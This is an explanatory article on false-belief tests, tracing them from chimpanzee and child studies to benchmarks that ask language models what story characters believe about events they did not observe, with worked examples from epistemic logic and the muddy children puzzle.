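# Testing whether language models can reason about what an agent has not observed

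## False-belief tests and their use on language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the everyday example of someone who sees a woman searching her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Psychologists have tested for this ability since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then, far more often, in young children. Since about 2018, computer scientists have given versions of the children's tests to programs that answer questions about text. Most of the programs tested today are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. In a typical test, the model is given a short story in which a character does not observe an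 event, such as an object being moved, and must answer a question about what that character believes or will do.

### From chimpanzees to false beliefs

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They said an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because imputing them makes it possible to predict what others will do.

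Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas that hung overhead, lay outside the bars or sat behind a box. After each tape she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution to the actor's problem, and she chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that the result alone could not rule out that she was completing a familiar sequence of actions, or choosing what she herself would do in the actor's place.

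The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the paper saw a further difficulty, which *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates with an example. Suppose A knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees B looking for food. A can predict that B will go to the basket without thinking about B's mind, simply because the chocolate is there. As long as B's belief is true, a respondent who reports the facts gives the same answer as one who reasons about beliefs. But if B wrongly thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard, B will go to the cupboard, and a respondent who relies on the real location will wrongly predict the basket. For this reason, psychologists settled on testing false beliefs.

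### The unexpected transfer task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the argument into a test for children in 1983. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells the story used in the test. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate. The correct answer is the cupboard, since Maxi did not see the move.

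Wimmer and Perner gave two such stories to children between three and nine and checked whether each child pointed to the object's original place both times. None of the three- to four-year-olds did, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to the study's abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry. Forgetting explains few of these errors, since the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of the cases they got wrong.

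A continuation of the story tested this more strictly. The protagonist wanted either to deceive a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Since he still thought it was in the old place, he would send the friend there and the rival to the new place, mistakenly giving the rival the real location. Of the children who had answered the first question correctly, 85% also worked this out. They could evidently use the false belief to predict what the character would do next, which is harder to explain as a lucky choice between two locations.

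The version most people know is the Sally-Anne task, a simplification that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) made to use with autistic children. The experimenter uses two dolls to show Sally putting a marble in her basket and going for a walk. Anne then moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the child says where Sally will look for the marble. In their study, 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome answered "the basket", but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. This result led to a long line of research on autism and theory of mind. Children who fail usually point to the box. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* compares their mistake to that of a playgoer who expects Romeo to live because Juliet is not really dead.

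### The unexpected contents task

In the second classic task, the false belief comes from a misleading container rather than from an object moved behind a character's back. *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) describes the procedure. The experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a British brand of chocolate sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube to show that it holds pencils, then puts them back and closes the lid. The experimenter then asks either what another child, who has not looked inside, will think is in the tube, or what the child first thought was in it. When asked the second question, 70% of three-year-olds answer "pencils", even though they said "Smarties" seconds earlier.

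In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) investigated why children of this age fail false-belief tests. They considered that the children might forget the essential facts, not grasp the ordinary expectation that misleads the other person, or misunderstand the question. Younger three-year-olds still had difficulty when they remembered the facts, and when the experimenters spelled out the expectation and guarded against misreadings of the question. Perner and his colleagues concluded that the children lacked a concept and so could not treat the same statement, such as "the tube holds Smarties", as true for somebody and false in fact.

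Barreau and Morton dispute this for the question about the child's own belief. They proposed that the sight of the pencils overwrites the earlier idea in the child's working memory before the child has stored it. To test this, they emptied a closed Smarties tube into a bag without letting the child see the contents, put the tube away, and only then revealed that the bag held marbles. The children had therefore finished with the tube before they saw anything that contradicted their belief about it, and they recalled that belief better than their belief about the bag. Earlier experiments that Barreau and Morton review also suggest that memory matters, though some of the results are odd. Children who had posted a picture of Smarties into a box before the reveal later recalled their belief 86% of the time. Children who had handled real Smarties did so only 44% of the time, and some of them claimed,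 while still chewing the sweets, that they had expected pencils. A wrong answer on this task can therefore come from a memory failure as well as from lacking the concept of belief.

### At what age children pass

By the late 1990s there were enough experiments for Wellman and colleagues to pool 178 studies and plot the share of correct answers against age. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They reached 50% correct at about 44 months and were reliably above chance from 48 months. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a guessing child would be right half the time. The youngest children did much worse than that, which means they consistently reported what was actually true.

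Transfer and contents tasks were equally hard. Children did equally well whether the experimenter asked where the character would look or what the character would think or say, and whether the question was about their own past belief or somebody else's. The odds of a correct answer roughly doubled when the experimenter presented the switch as a trick on the character, and also when the object was gone, for instance because someone had used up Maxi's chocolate. Both changes helped by about the same amount at every age, and children still shifted from mostly wrong to mostly right answers as they got older. Children in different countries pass somewhat earlier or later, but their performance improves with age in the same way.

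Failing a false-belief test is weak evidence that a child lacks theory of mind, although Bloom and German consider passing informative. They note that, besides understanding belief, the child must follow two characters, appreciate that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is about where Sally will look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task that doesn't involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. The classic false-belief tasks require an answer to a direct question. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) argue that tasks which record a child's spontaneous responses reveal an understanding of false belief well before the age of four. The infant findings are contested, and most researchers still date the ability to the preschool years.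 Tests on language models have nearly always used direct questions.

### What changes when the respondent is a language model

A text version of the Sally-Anne story for a language model might read: "Sally puts her marble in the basket. Sally goes out for a walk. Anne moves the marble to the box. Sally comes back." The question follows in the same text. The model reads all of it, including the sentence about the move, and must answer from the perspective of Sally, who knows less than it does. A child watching the puppet show also sees Anne move the marble, but has to remember the earlier events. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that current models process the whole input together and can draw on any earlier passage, so both locations remain available when the model answers. However, the child can see Sally leave the room and see that the door is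 shut, while the model must infer from "goes out for a walk" that Sally did not see the move.

Researchers say that a character has *access* to an event or fact if the character could see, hear, read or understand it. Sally has no access to the move while she is on her walk, but she would if she watched it through the window. Children take account of access early. Bloom and German describe an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds asked a parent to fetch a toy from a high shelf. The children named the toy and gestured towards it more often if the parent had been absent when someone put it there. Children generally understand that a person can lack a piece of knowledge before they understand that a person can believe something false.

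A *first-order* belief question concerns what a character believes about the world: "Where does Sally think the marble is?" A *second-order* question concerns what one character believes about another's belief: "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks the marble is?" Premack and Woodruff gave an example with further nesting, "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", and judged that about four such steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

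A false-belief item detects respondents who simply report where the object is, but not those who always name where it started. To detect the second group, researchers add a *true-belief control*, a matched question in which the character sees the object move. If Sally watches from the doorway while Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box, the right answer is the box. The control matters more for models than for small children, because children usually err by naming the real location, while a model's training text may contain the Sally-Anne story many times, always with "basket" as the answer.

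Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call *chain-of-thought*. For the story above, it might read, "Sally left before Anne moved the marble, so she did not see the move and will look in the basket." Developers now train many models to do this by default, and testers can ask for it in the instructions given to others. Reasoning first can change the score, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model did so.

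### From question-answering datasets to a dispute

The first tests of this kind for language systems came before today's chatbots. In 2018 Aida Nematzadeh and colleagues published a question-answering dataset modelled on the children's tasks, with short stories about people who put objects in containers, move them and leave rooms. In 2019 Matthew Le and colleagues published a revised set, ToMi, which later researchers used widely. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes the field's rapid growth since then into dozens of benchmarks that also cover desires, emotions, intentions and what characters can perceive.

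Public debate began when general-purpose models started to answer false-belief stories, a task they had not been built for. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues concluded that GPT-3, then one of the largest models, fell well short of people on ToMi. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that newer models solved many false-belief stories written for his study, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them as a by-product of learning language. Within weeks the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to such stories were enough to make a model fail.

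Kosinski and Ullman disagreed about what it means for a language model to pass a false-belief test. As Sarıtaş and colleagues summarise his argument, Kosinski held that we must either grant theory of mind to a model that passes or reconsider what the test has measured in children. Ullman rejected both conclusions, arguing that the tests can be valid for people even if we doubt a machine that passes them. A language model may well have been trained on decades of psychology papers containing the stories and their answers, which a preschooler has not read. Leading models now routinely pass the classic tests as originally written.

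## When leaving out a fact is enough and when an inference is needed

A model can answer the standard Sally-Anne question by ignoring the sentence about Anne moving the marble, because the rest of the story leads to the right answer, "the basket". Some other questions about what a person has not observed require an inference, because the remaining text doesn't state the answer. *Jev-ToM* (2026) notes that theory-of-mind tests differ both in the evidence a character has and in the reasoning a model must do. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the filtering method SimToM, similarly separates hiding what a character doesn't know from inferring what the text leaves unstated. The classification below builds on these remarks, but it is new and not standard in the field.

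### Events and who perceived them

A test author can write a story as a list of events, e1 to en, and record who perceived each one. In the running example, Liam leaves a letter in a drawer and Owen moves it to a safe.

| Event | Does Liam perceive it? | Does Owen perceive it? |
|---|---|---|
| e1: Liam puts the letter in the drawer | yes | yes |
| e2: Liam leaves the office | yes | yes |
| e3: Owen moves the letter to the safe | no | yes |
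| e4: Liam comes back | yes | yes |

The *filtered story* for a character keeps only the events that the character perceived, in their original order. Liam's filtered story is e1, e2, e4, and Owen's is the whole list. Someone who reads only Liam's version will correctly say that he will look for the letter in the drawer. An item is *answerable after filtering* if someone can read its correct answer directly from a correctly filtered story.

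Logicians and computer scientists use much the same representation. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) represents the Sally-Anne story as four events in dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of how knowledge changes as things happen, and records that Sally does not see Anne move the marble. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, translate test stories into a planning language that records what each character has seen and heard. They argue that stories about moved objects and stories told as conversations have the same structure, a chain of events, each of which changes the state of the world. In a conversation, everyone present hears each remark, and the audience changes when somebody joins or leaves.

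Stories seldom state who perceived what, so the reader has to infer it. Some tests make this step harder on purpose, such as SimpleToM, which according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) avoids words like "sees" and "thinks". A model that misjudges who perceived what will filter the story incorrectly, but correct filtering would still have led to the answer.

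Even the answer "the drawer" rests on an assumption, because nothing in Liam's filtered story guarantees that the letter stayed where he put it. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013) calls this assumption a "principle of inertia": people keep a belief over time unless they come to believe something to the contrary. Hu, Li and Xu (2024), in *Beyond Static Assumptions*, describe a formal version, the Justified Perspective model. When agent i cannot see a variable v at time t, the rule is roughly

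what i believes about v at time t = the value of v at the latest time, up to t, when i observed it.

Liam last observed the letter at e1, so he believes it is in the drawer. This answer relies on inertia, the expectation that things stay as they were last observed, so the boundary between reading an answer off and inferring it is partly a matter of convention. Here, an item counts as answerable after filtering if it needs nothing beyond inertia.

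### When the character relies on an expectation

Suppose Owen locks any loose letters in the safe at six every evening, and Liam knows this. Liam leaves at five and comes back the next morning. Filtering removes the move, as before, so the last location in the remaining text is still the drawer. But Liam will go to the safe, because he expects Owen to have followed his habit. A model that filters the story and reports the last location will get this wrong.

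Suppose Owen forgot to move the letter that evening and it is still in the drawer. Liam will go to the safe anyway, but this time his belief is false. No event in the full story puts the letter in the safe, so no selection of those events can either.

A label can also create an expectation, as it does with the Smarties tube. If the safe is labeled "Passports" but holds only the letter, and Liam has never looked inside, he will think it contains passports. Filtering removes the fact that the letter is in the safe, but the reader still has to infer the passports from knowing that labels usually describe contents. However, the word "Passports" remains in the filtered text, so a model could answer correctly just by copying it. The item about Owen's habit is a better test of whether the model understands the expectation.

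Hu and colleagues developed their own model to cover expected changes. They replace the last observed value with a prediction based on what the agent has observed so far. If an agent sees that a quantity is 1 at the first moment and 3 at the third, but misses the second and fourth, a suitable prediction function fills in 2 and 4. Their examples of things that keep changing unobserved include a falling ball and a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. The modeler must specify how each kind of variable changes. Similarly, the writer of a story about Owen's habit must establish both the habit and Liam's knowledge of it in the text. Otherwise, "the drawer" is a valid answer.

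### When the character has a clue

The original story can be changed so that Liam opens the drawer when he returns and finds it empty. His filtered story then consists of putting the letter away, leaving, coming back and seeing an empty drawer. Asked what Liam thinks happened, a model should answer that somebody moved the letter while he was out. This roughly describes e3, the event that the filter removed. Liam infers it from its effects, and a model answering for him must do the same. How much he can infer depends on what else he knows. If he knows that Owen was the only person in the office and that the safe is the only other place Owen would put a letter, he can work out the whole event.

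The Justified Perspective model drops Liam's old belief that the letter is in the drawer, because he would now see the letter if it were there. The model then records no value for the letter's location. Filtering and inertia correctly remove the old belief, but forming a new one requires something else.

The empty drawer gives Liam negative evidence, because he learns that the letter is not there. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a cabinet that a character has never opened, which remains an open possibility. They also point out that the same failed search can support different conclusions. In their example, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. A list of the events Kevin perceived is the same whatever Jessica believed. But if she believed the magazine was in the cabinet,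 she was trying to help and was mistaken, while if she believed it was on the table, she was probably misleading him.

The absence of a reaction can also be a clue to what someone knows. Suppose Liam announces that the letter is missing, and Owen, who has worried about it all week, calmly goes on reading. Liam can infer that Owen already knows where it is. He notices the missing reaction only because he knows how Owen would have behaved if the news had surprised him.

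A puzzle from 1942 depends entirely on an inference like this. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) reproduces it from a book of mathematical recreations by Maurice Kraitchik. Three philosophers, A, B and C, fall asleep under a tree, and a joker paints their faces black. They wake up and all laugh at one another, until A suddenly stops. He has noticed that B, who is laughing and so presumably thinks his own face is clean, is not puzzled by C's laughter. If A's face were clean too, B would see nothing for C to laugh at. B must therefore think that C is laughing at A, so A concludes that his own face is black.

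### When the reader must work out what the character saw

Filtering a story requires knowing who perceived each event. Suppose the text doesn't say whether Liam glanced back through the glass door while Owen was moving the letter. Liam's filtered story could then either include the move or omit it, and nothing up to that point settles which is right. If Liam then returns and goes straight to the safe, this suggests that he saw the move. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how strongly.

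Suppose the probability that Liam knows about the move is 0.2 before he does anything. If he knows, the chance that he goes to the safe is 0.9. If he doesn't, he might still go there for some other reason, with a chance of 0.1. Then

P(knows | goes to the safe) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69.

Liam's going to the safe raises the probability that he knows from 0.2 to about 0.7. If he had gone to the drawer instead, and these were his only two options, the probability would have fallen to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or about 0.03.

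The result depends heavily on how often Liam would go to the safe anyway. If he keeps his cash there and would go half the time even without knowing about the letter, the probability that he knows about it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or about 0.31. An author who wants a single right answer must rule out other reasons for the character's behaviour, or ask only which explanation is more likely.

*Inverse planning* systems formalise this reasoning from actions back to beliefs and goals, and the household scenes in the benchmark MMToM-QA require it. An example from Yi and colleagues shows that a model can fail at this inference even with a correct record of what the character saw. Karen opens a microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there. The usual inference is that she doesn't want them, but GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips.

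Children can make inferences of this kind from behaviour. *Who Peeked?*, a study of how children explain improbable success, suggests that they use proportions and ordering to infer whether people knew which gumballs they were picking. The paper notes that the task may not have required children to think about knowledge as such. Similarly, a model could give the right answer about Liam without considering what he saw, if it has learned that people who go straight to an object usually know where it is.

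### When the question is about the missing event

Anyone who has the full story can easily tell that the answer to "Does Liam know that the letter has moved?" is no. The question is confusing for a model that has only Liam's filtered story, because the letter never moves in that version. The model might reply that the letter is still in the drawer, which Liam believes but which doesn't answer the question. It might also reply "no" on the grounds that the letter never moved, which is the correct answer for the wrong reason. The filtered story can't be used to answer "What has Liam missed?" because it leaves out the events he missed.

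The model can answer both questions by comparing the full story with Liam's filtered version. Liam missed exactly the events that appear only in the full story. The comparison doesn't require clues or expectations, but it does require the fact that filtering removes.

Some benchmarks directly test whether a model can compare what happened with what a character knows. FANToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave, includes questions about who has access to a piece of information and who could answer a question about it. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) bases a prompting method on the same comparison. The model states that a character does not know about the events they missed, so those events must stay in its context rather than be deleted.

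### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has a definition that connects filtering with inference. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, start from the idea that a person's information usually leaves several possibilities open. They call each complete possibility a *world*. Someone walking through sunny San Francisco with no news from London cannot rule out a world where it is raining in London, or one where it is sunny there. In all of these worlds, however, it is sunny in San Francisco. The definition is:

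agent i knows a fact in world s if and only if the fact is true in every world that i cannot tell apart from s.

Liam cannot tell two complete stories apart if they leave him with the same filtered story. He knows only what is true in every complete story that would have given him the same observations. When he returns, before he opens the drawer, these include a story where Owen moved the letter to the safe, one where Owen threw it away and one where Owen never touched it. So Liam does not know where the letter is, and under this strict definition he wouldn't know even if it had stayed in the drawer. He *believes* it is in the drawer because, by inertia, he takes the story with no interference to be the most likely one. Such a belief can be false, unlike knowledge under this definition, which must be true because the actual story is always among those the agent considers possible.

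New observations remove worlds from the list. When Liam finds the drawer empty, he can rule out every world in which the letter is still there. *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to test models on images where something blocks part of the view. If two objects of the same kind are visible and a third could be hidden, "at least two" is true in every compatible world, but "exactly two" is undetermined. A further image may rule out some of these worlds or none, but it can't add any.

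### The muddy children

In the muddy children puzzle, a child learns a fact that she has neither observed nor been told. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes.

Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen that. Since their father had just said that at least one of them was muddy, Bob would have known that he was muddy and answered yes the first time. He answered no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way about Alice.

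A third child makes it easier to see how possible worlds are ruled out. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) traces the puzzle for Alice and Bob, who are muddy, and Carol, who is clean. The table labels this world MMC (muddy, muddy, clean) and uses the same order of children for the other worlds.

| Step | Worlds removed | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | none | 8 |
| "At least one of you is muddy" | CCC | 7 |
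| First question: all three say no | MCC, CMC, CCM | 4 |
| Second question: Alice and Bob say yes, Carol says no | MMM, MCM, CMM | 1 (MMC) |

The first round of answers removes the worlds with a single muddy child, because that child would have seen two clean foreheads and said yes. Alice sees that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean, so she had only MMC and CMC to consider. With CMC removed, she knows that she is muddy, and Bob can reason likewise. Carol sees two muddy foreheads, so she can't tell whether the world is MMM or MMC and says no. Alice and Bob say yes, which they could not have done if Carol were also muddy, so she learns that she is clean. In general, if there are k muddy children, they first say yes when the father asks the kth question.

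The father's statement matters even though Alice and Bob can each already see somebody with mud on their forehead. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, proves that without it the children would keep answering no forever. In the two-child version, if the father had said nothing, Bob would have answered no whether or not Alice was muddy, so she could have learned nothing from his answer. The statement makes it *common knowledge* that somebody is muddy: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the father had told each child privately, Alice would not have known that Bob had heard it, and her reasoning would have failed.

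Deleting unseen events cannot produce this reasoning. In the two-child story, the only relevant fact that Alice does not perceive is the mud on her own forehead. A correct filter removes that fact and keeps Bob's muddy forehead, the father's statement, the questions and the answers. Alice reaches her conclusion by considering what Bob would have known if her forehead were clean, and comparing the "yes" he would then have given with his actual "no". A filter cannot supply that "yes", because it can only select from events that took place.

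The filter is still useful because it shows what Alice has to go on and prevents a model from simply copying the fact that she is muddy. But the answer also depends on Alice knowing that Bob heard their father, is telling the truth and is clever enough to draw the right conclusion. Fagin and colleagues assume that everyone works out every consequence of the information they have, which logicians call *logical omniscience*. They acknowledge that a child who was not particularly bright might have enough information to answer yes without realising it. If a test story is about ordinary people rather than perfect reasoners, "Alice doesn't know" may be a reasonable answer, so puzzle-writers usually specify how well the characters reason.

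Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models puzzles of this type. Each puzzle had ten agents, and the model played one of them. It received the answers from earlier rounds and had to reply at the point where its agent could first work out its own status. Some puzzles used classic settings such as the muddy children, and others used new ones, such as gymnasts who each know which of the others have reached a final but not whether they have. Most of the models solved both kinds when every agent could see all the others. Accuracy fell sharply for every model when each agent could see only a random selection of the others.

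Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly match a puzzle to a familiar pattern. The standard version can be solved this way, by applying the rule that a child who sees m muddy foreheads and hears only "no" for m rounds must be muddy. No comparable rule exists when everyone sees a different part of the group, so the solver has to eliminate possible worlds step by step. These puzzles are also inherently harder, as the researchers acknowledge, so the drop in accuracy does not prove that the models relied on the rule. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI and Google have both since released stronger models.

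## Writing the stories, asking the questions and scoring the answers

A model's answer to one story about a marble or a muddy forehead is weak evidence that it can reason, because it may have seen the story in training or guessed correctly. Researchers therefore build benchmarks, which are collections of hundreds or thousands of items, each with an accepted answer. They have to decide how to produce the stories, what makes an answer correct and how to combine many replies into one score. The scoring method is easy to overlook, but it can change a model's result from respectable to very poor.

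### Templates, and language models that fill them in

ToMi, the 2019 dataset, uses the simplest method, in which a program fills in a template. In one of its stories, Carter and Abigail are on a porch with a potato in a green suitcase. After Abigail goes into the hall, Carter moves the potato to a green envelope. Oliver, who dislikes the kitchen, then enters the hall too. The question is where Abigail will look for the potato. The answer is the green suitcase, and Oliver's arrival doesn't affect it. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, Le, Boureau and Nickel had the program track every character's beliefs as it generated a story, so no human had to judge the answers. The program also rejected stories until it had equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories.

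An answer produced this way depends on the program's assumptions about who sees what, which the reader may not share. In the potato story, for example, someone in the hall might be able to see the porch. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, criticised ToMi for this kind of ambiguity. They also objected that its questions require the reader to track many people and places, so a wrong answer may come from losing track rather than from misjudging a belief.

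Gandhi and colleagues' own benchmark, BigToM, uses a *causal template*, a list of slots for the parts of a story that affect one another: what the character wants, perceives and believes, an event that changes the situation, whether the character notices it, and what the character does next. GPT-4 wrote a sentence for each slot, and a program joined the sentences into stories. In one example, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The correct answer depends on a single sentence about whether Noor sees the swap. If she does, she believes the pitcher holds almond milk; otherwise, she still believes it holds oat milk. The researchers produced 200 filled templates and drew 25 versions from each, for a total of 5,000 items.

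Most of the main questions in BigToM are forward questions, in which the reader infers a character's belief or action from what the character perceived. In the *backward-belief* questions, the reader infers a belief from an action. In one story, Mei, a pearl diver, spots a promising oyster on the seabed. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. The story doesn't say whether Mei noticed, but it does say that she dives down to collect the oyster. The reader has to infer from the dive that she missed the octopus and still expects a pearl. People found these questions hard, choosing the intended answer 82% of the time when the character's action implied a true belief and 72% when it implied a false one. Gandhi and colleagues attributed the difficulty to real uncertainty about what the character had noticed. In 2023, GPT-4, without a worked example, answered both the true-belief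 and the false-belief version correctly for 40% of the backward-belief stories, compared with at least 90% for forward belief.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of the templates. One judged that 92% followed the intended structure, and the other 96%. Since GPT-4 both wrote the stories and took the test, the researchers also had Claude 2 write a separate set. GPT-4 scored about the same on that set and did better than Claude 2, so writing the test had apparently not given GPT-4 much of an advantage.

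The characters in ToMi move objects for no reason. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave the characters in *OpenToM* preferences, personalities and motives. Their stories are also longer, averaging 194 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 45 in the 999 ToMi stories they counted. In their sample story, Sam loves rubber ducks, but Amy thinks he hates them. Both notice one in a bucket. Amy is considerate, so she puts it in her own backpack to keep it away from Sam. She doesn't know that Sam sees her do it.

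OpenToM has 696 stories with 23 questions each, about 16,000 in all. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories from prepared plots, and human annotators revised them. Annotators answered some of the questions, and logical rules determined the answers to others. The questions cover where Sam thinks the duck is, whether it has become harder for him to get at, and how he feels about what Amy did. Answering the second requires knowing that people don't normally take things from someone else's backpack.

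The question about Sam's feelings is easy to get wrong because the reader knows that Amy meant well, but Sam has seen only that she took something he loves. The accepted answer is therefore that he has a negative attitude. Xu and colleagues examined the cases where GPT-4-Turbo mistook a positive attitude for a negative one. In more than 95% of them, the person who moved the object had an inconsiderate or negativistic personality. The observer in these stories does not know the other person's personality, so the model had probably used a description available only to the reader.

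### Programs that search for or control the story

A fixed benchmark gets easier as models improve, and its items may end up in their training data. To address this, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built ExploreToM, a program that writes new stories and searches for ones that a chosen model gets wrong. A story is a sequence of actions, such as entering a room, salting an apple or telling someone a secret. The researchers programmed how each type of action changes the world and everyone's beliefs, and they allowed for secret observers and distracted bystanders. If Beth salts an apple while Diane secretly watches, Diane knows about the salt, but Beth doesn't know that Diane knows. A typical question is "Does Anne know the apple is salted?", and the program takes the answer from its record of the characters' beliefs.

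The number of possible stories is enormous, so the program uses A*, a standard search algorithm that extends the most promising partial solutions first. It gives each partial story *s* a score

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and h(s) is a penalty for stories unlikely to meet the builder's requirements, such as a certain number of characters. To calculate the penalty, the program tries 50 random continuations and multiplies the share that fail the requirements by 0.1. If a model answers 40% of the questions correctly and 20 of the 50 continuations fail, the score is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. The program prefers low scores, and so builds on the stories that already confuse the model.

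Sclar and colleagues generated ten stories in each of 162 settings for every model they targeted. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 9% to 77% across 18 groups of stories, and was lowest on stories where characters moved objects between containers and rooms. Because the program searches for difficult stories, neither figure estimates GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary ones. In a trial with another model, the search lowered accuracy by only two points compared with generating many stories and keeping the hardest, although it did find shorter stories.

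A person who answered 100 of the questions agreed with the program on 99. After a language model rewrote the stories in more natural prose, agreement fell to 89 on another 100 questions, probably because the rewriting introduced ambiguities. Sclar and colleagues therefore used the plain versions for testing and the rewritten ones only for training.

About half of the questions had the same answer whichever character they were about. These need only *state tracking*, an accurate record of where things are and who is present. GPT-4o did worse on them (37%) than on questions where the answer depended on the character (58%). A low score on ExploreToM may therefore reflect poor state tracking as much as difficulty with beliefs.

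*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) presents StorySim, which also generates stories by program but lets the experimenter control when the important events happen. The experimenter writes a *storyboard* that fixes a few events, and the program fills the rest of the story with random movements consistent with them. In a typical story, Bob and Alice meet in a room, and Bob sees her leave for a second one. Later she moves to a third without his knowledge. The question is "Where does Bob think Alice is?" and the answer is the second room. The experimenter can vary how long Alice stays in the second room and can fill out the story with other characters' movements. StorySim has no fixed number of stories, and the main experiments gave each model 100 stories of 100 events each.

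This precision makes it possible to pair a belief question with a plain question about the same event, one that mentions no beliefs. In the second-order version, the belief question is where one character thinks another thinks a third person is. The plain question is where the third person went when all three were in the same room. Both have the same answer. Every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and several Qwen 3.5 models, did better on the plain question, so keeping track of a hundred events can't be the only difficulty. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 differed by only nine points on the belief question, though the models are roughly two years apart.

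Some failures had little to do with beliefs. GPT-4 often replied that it did not have enough information, and the reasoning model R1 sometimes ran out of tokens while restating the story. The most common wrong answer was the first place where the characters had met. Both GPT-4 and R1 scored 100% on a standard Sally-Anne story of five events, but 75% and 87%, respectively, on random stories of the same length.

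### An inventory drawn from psychology

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover much more of theory of mind than false beliefs. Its 46 tasks cover emotions, desires, jokes and lies as well as beliefs, and contain 8,513 entries in Chinese and English. Four of the tasks are new, and the rest are adapted from developmental and clinical psychology. One new task, based on the fable of the blind men and the elephant, tests whether a model understands that someone who relies on a single sense can get an object wrong, for example when touching a wax apple in the dark.

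GPT-5.1 wrote most of the scenes from Tong and colleagues' examples. Two trained graduate students then answered each question independently, and another expert reviewed the items where a student disagreed with GPT-5.1 or flagged a problem. The researchers asked each four-option question five times with the options in different orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picks the first option gains no advantage.

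GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max both scored above 80% overall. But GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on See-Know, a task about whether someone who has or hasn't perceived something would know it, compared with 96% on a task about hidden emotions that children master later. Across all 22 models, the median score on the perception tasks was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though human annotators agreed on every answer. The models had to reply with only a letter, and some might have done better if they had been allowed to reason first about who could see what.

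These benchmarks differ in how much a correct filter would help the reader. The table sorts their first-order questions by whether the reader can answer them after filtering.

| Benchmark | Answerable after filtering | Needs something more |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where a character will look for an object | None of the first-order belief questions |
| BigToM | Forward belief | Forward action (what someone with that belief and desire would do); backward belief (whether the character saw the event) |
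| OpenToM | Where a character thinks an object is | Accessibility (social norms); attitude (the character's own preferences) |
| ExploreToM | Where a character will look for an object | Whether a character knows of an event, which requires the full story |
| StorySim | Where one character thinks another is | Goals and preferences |
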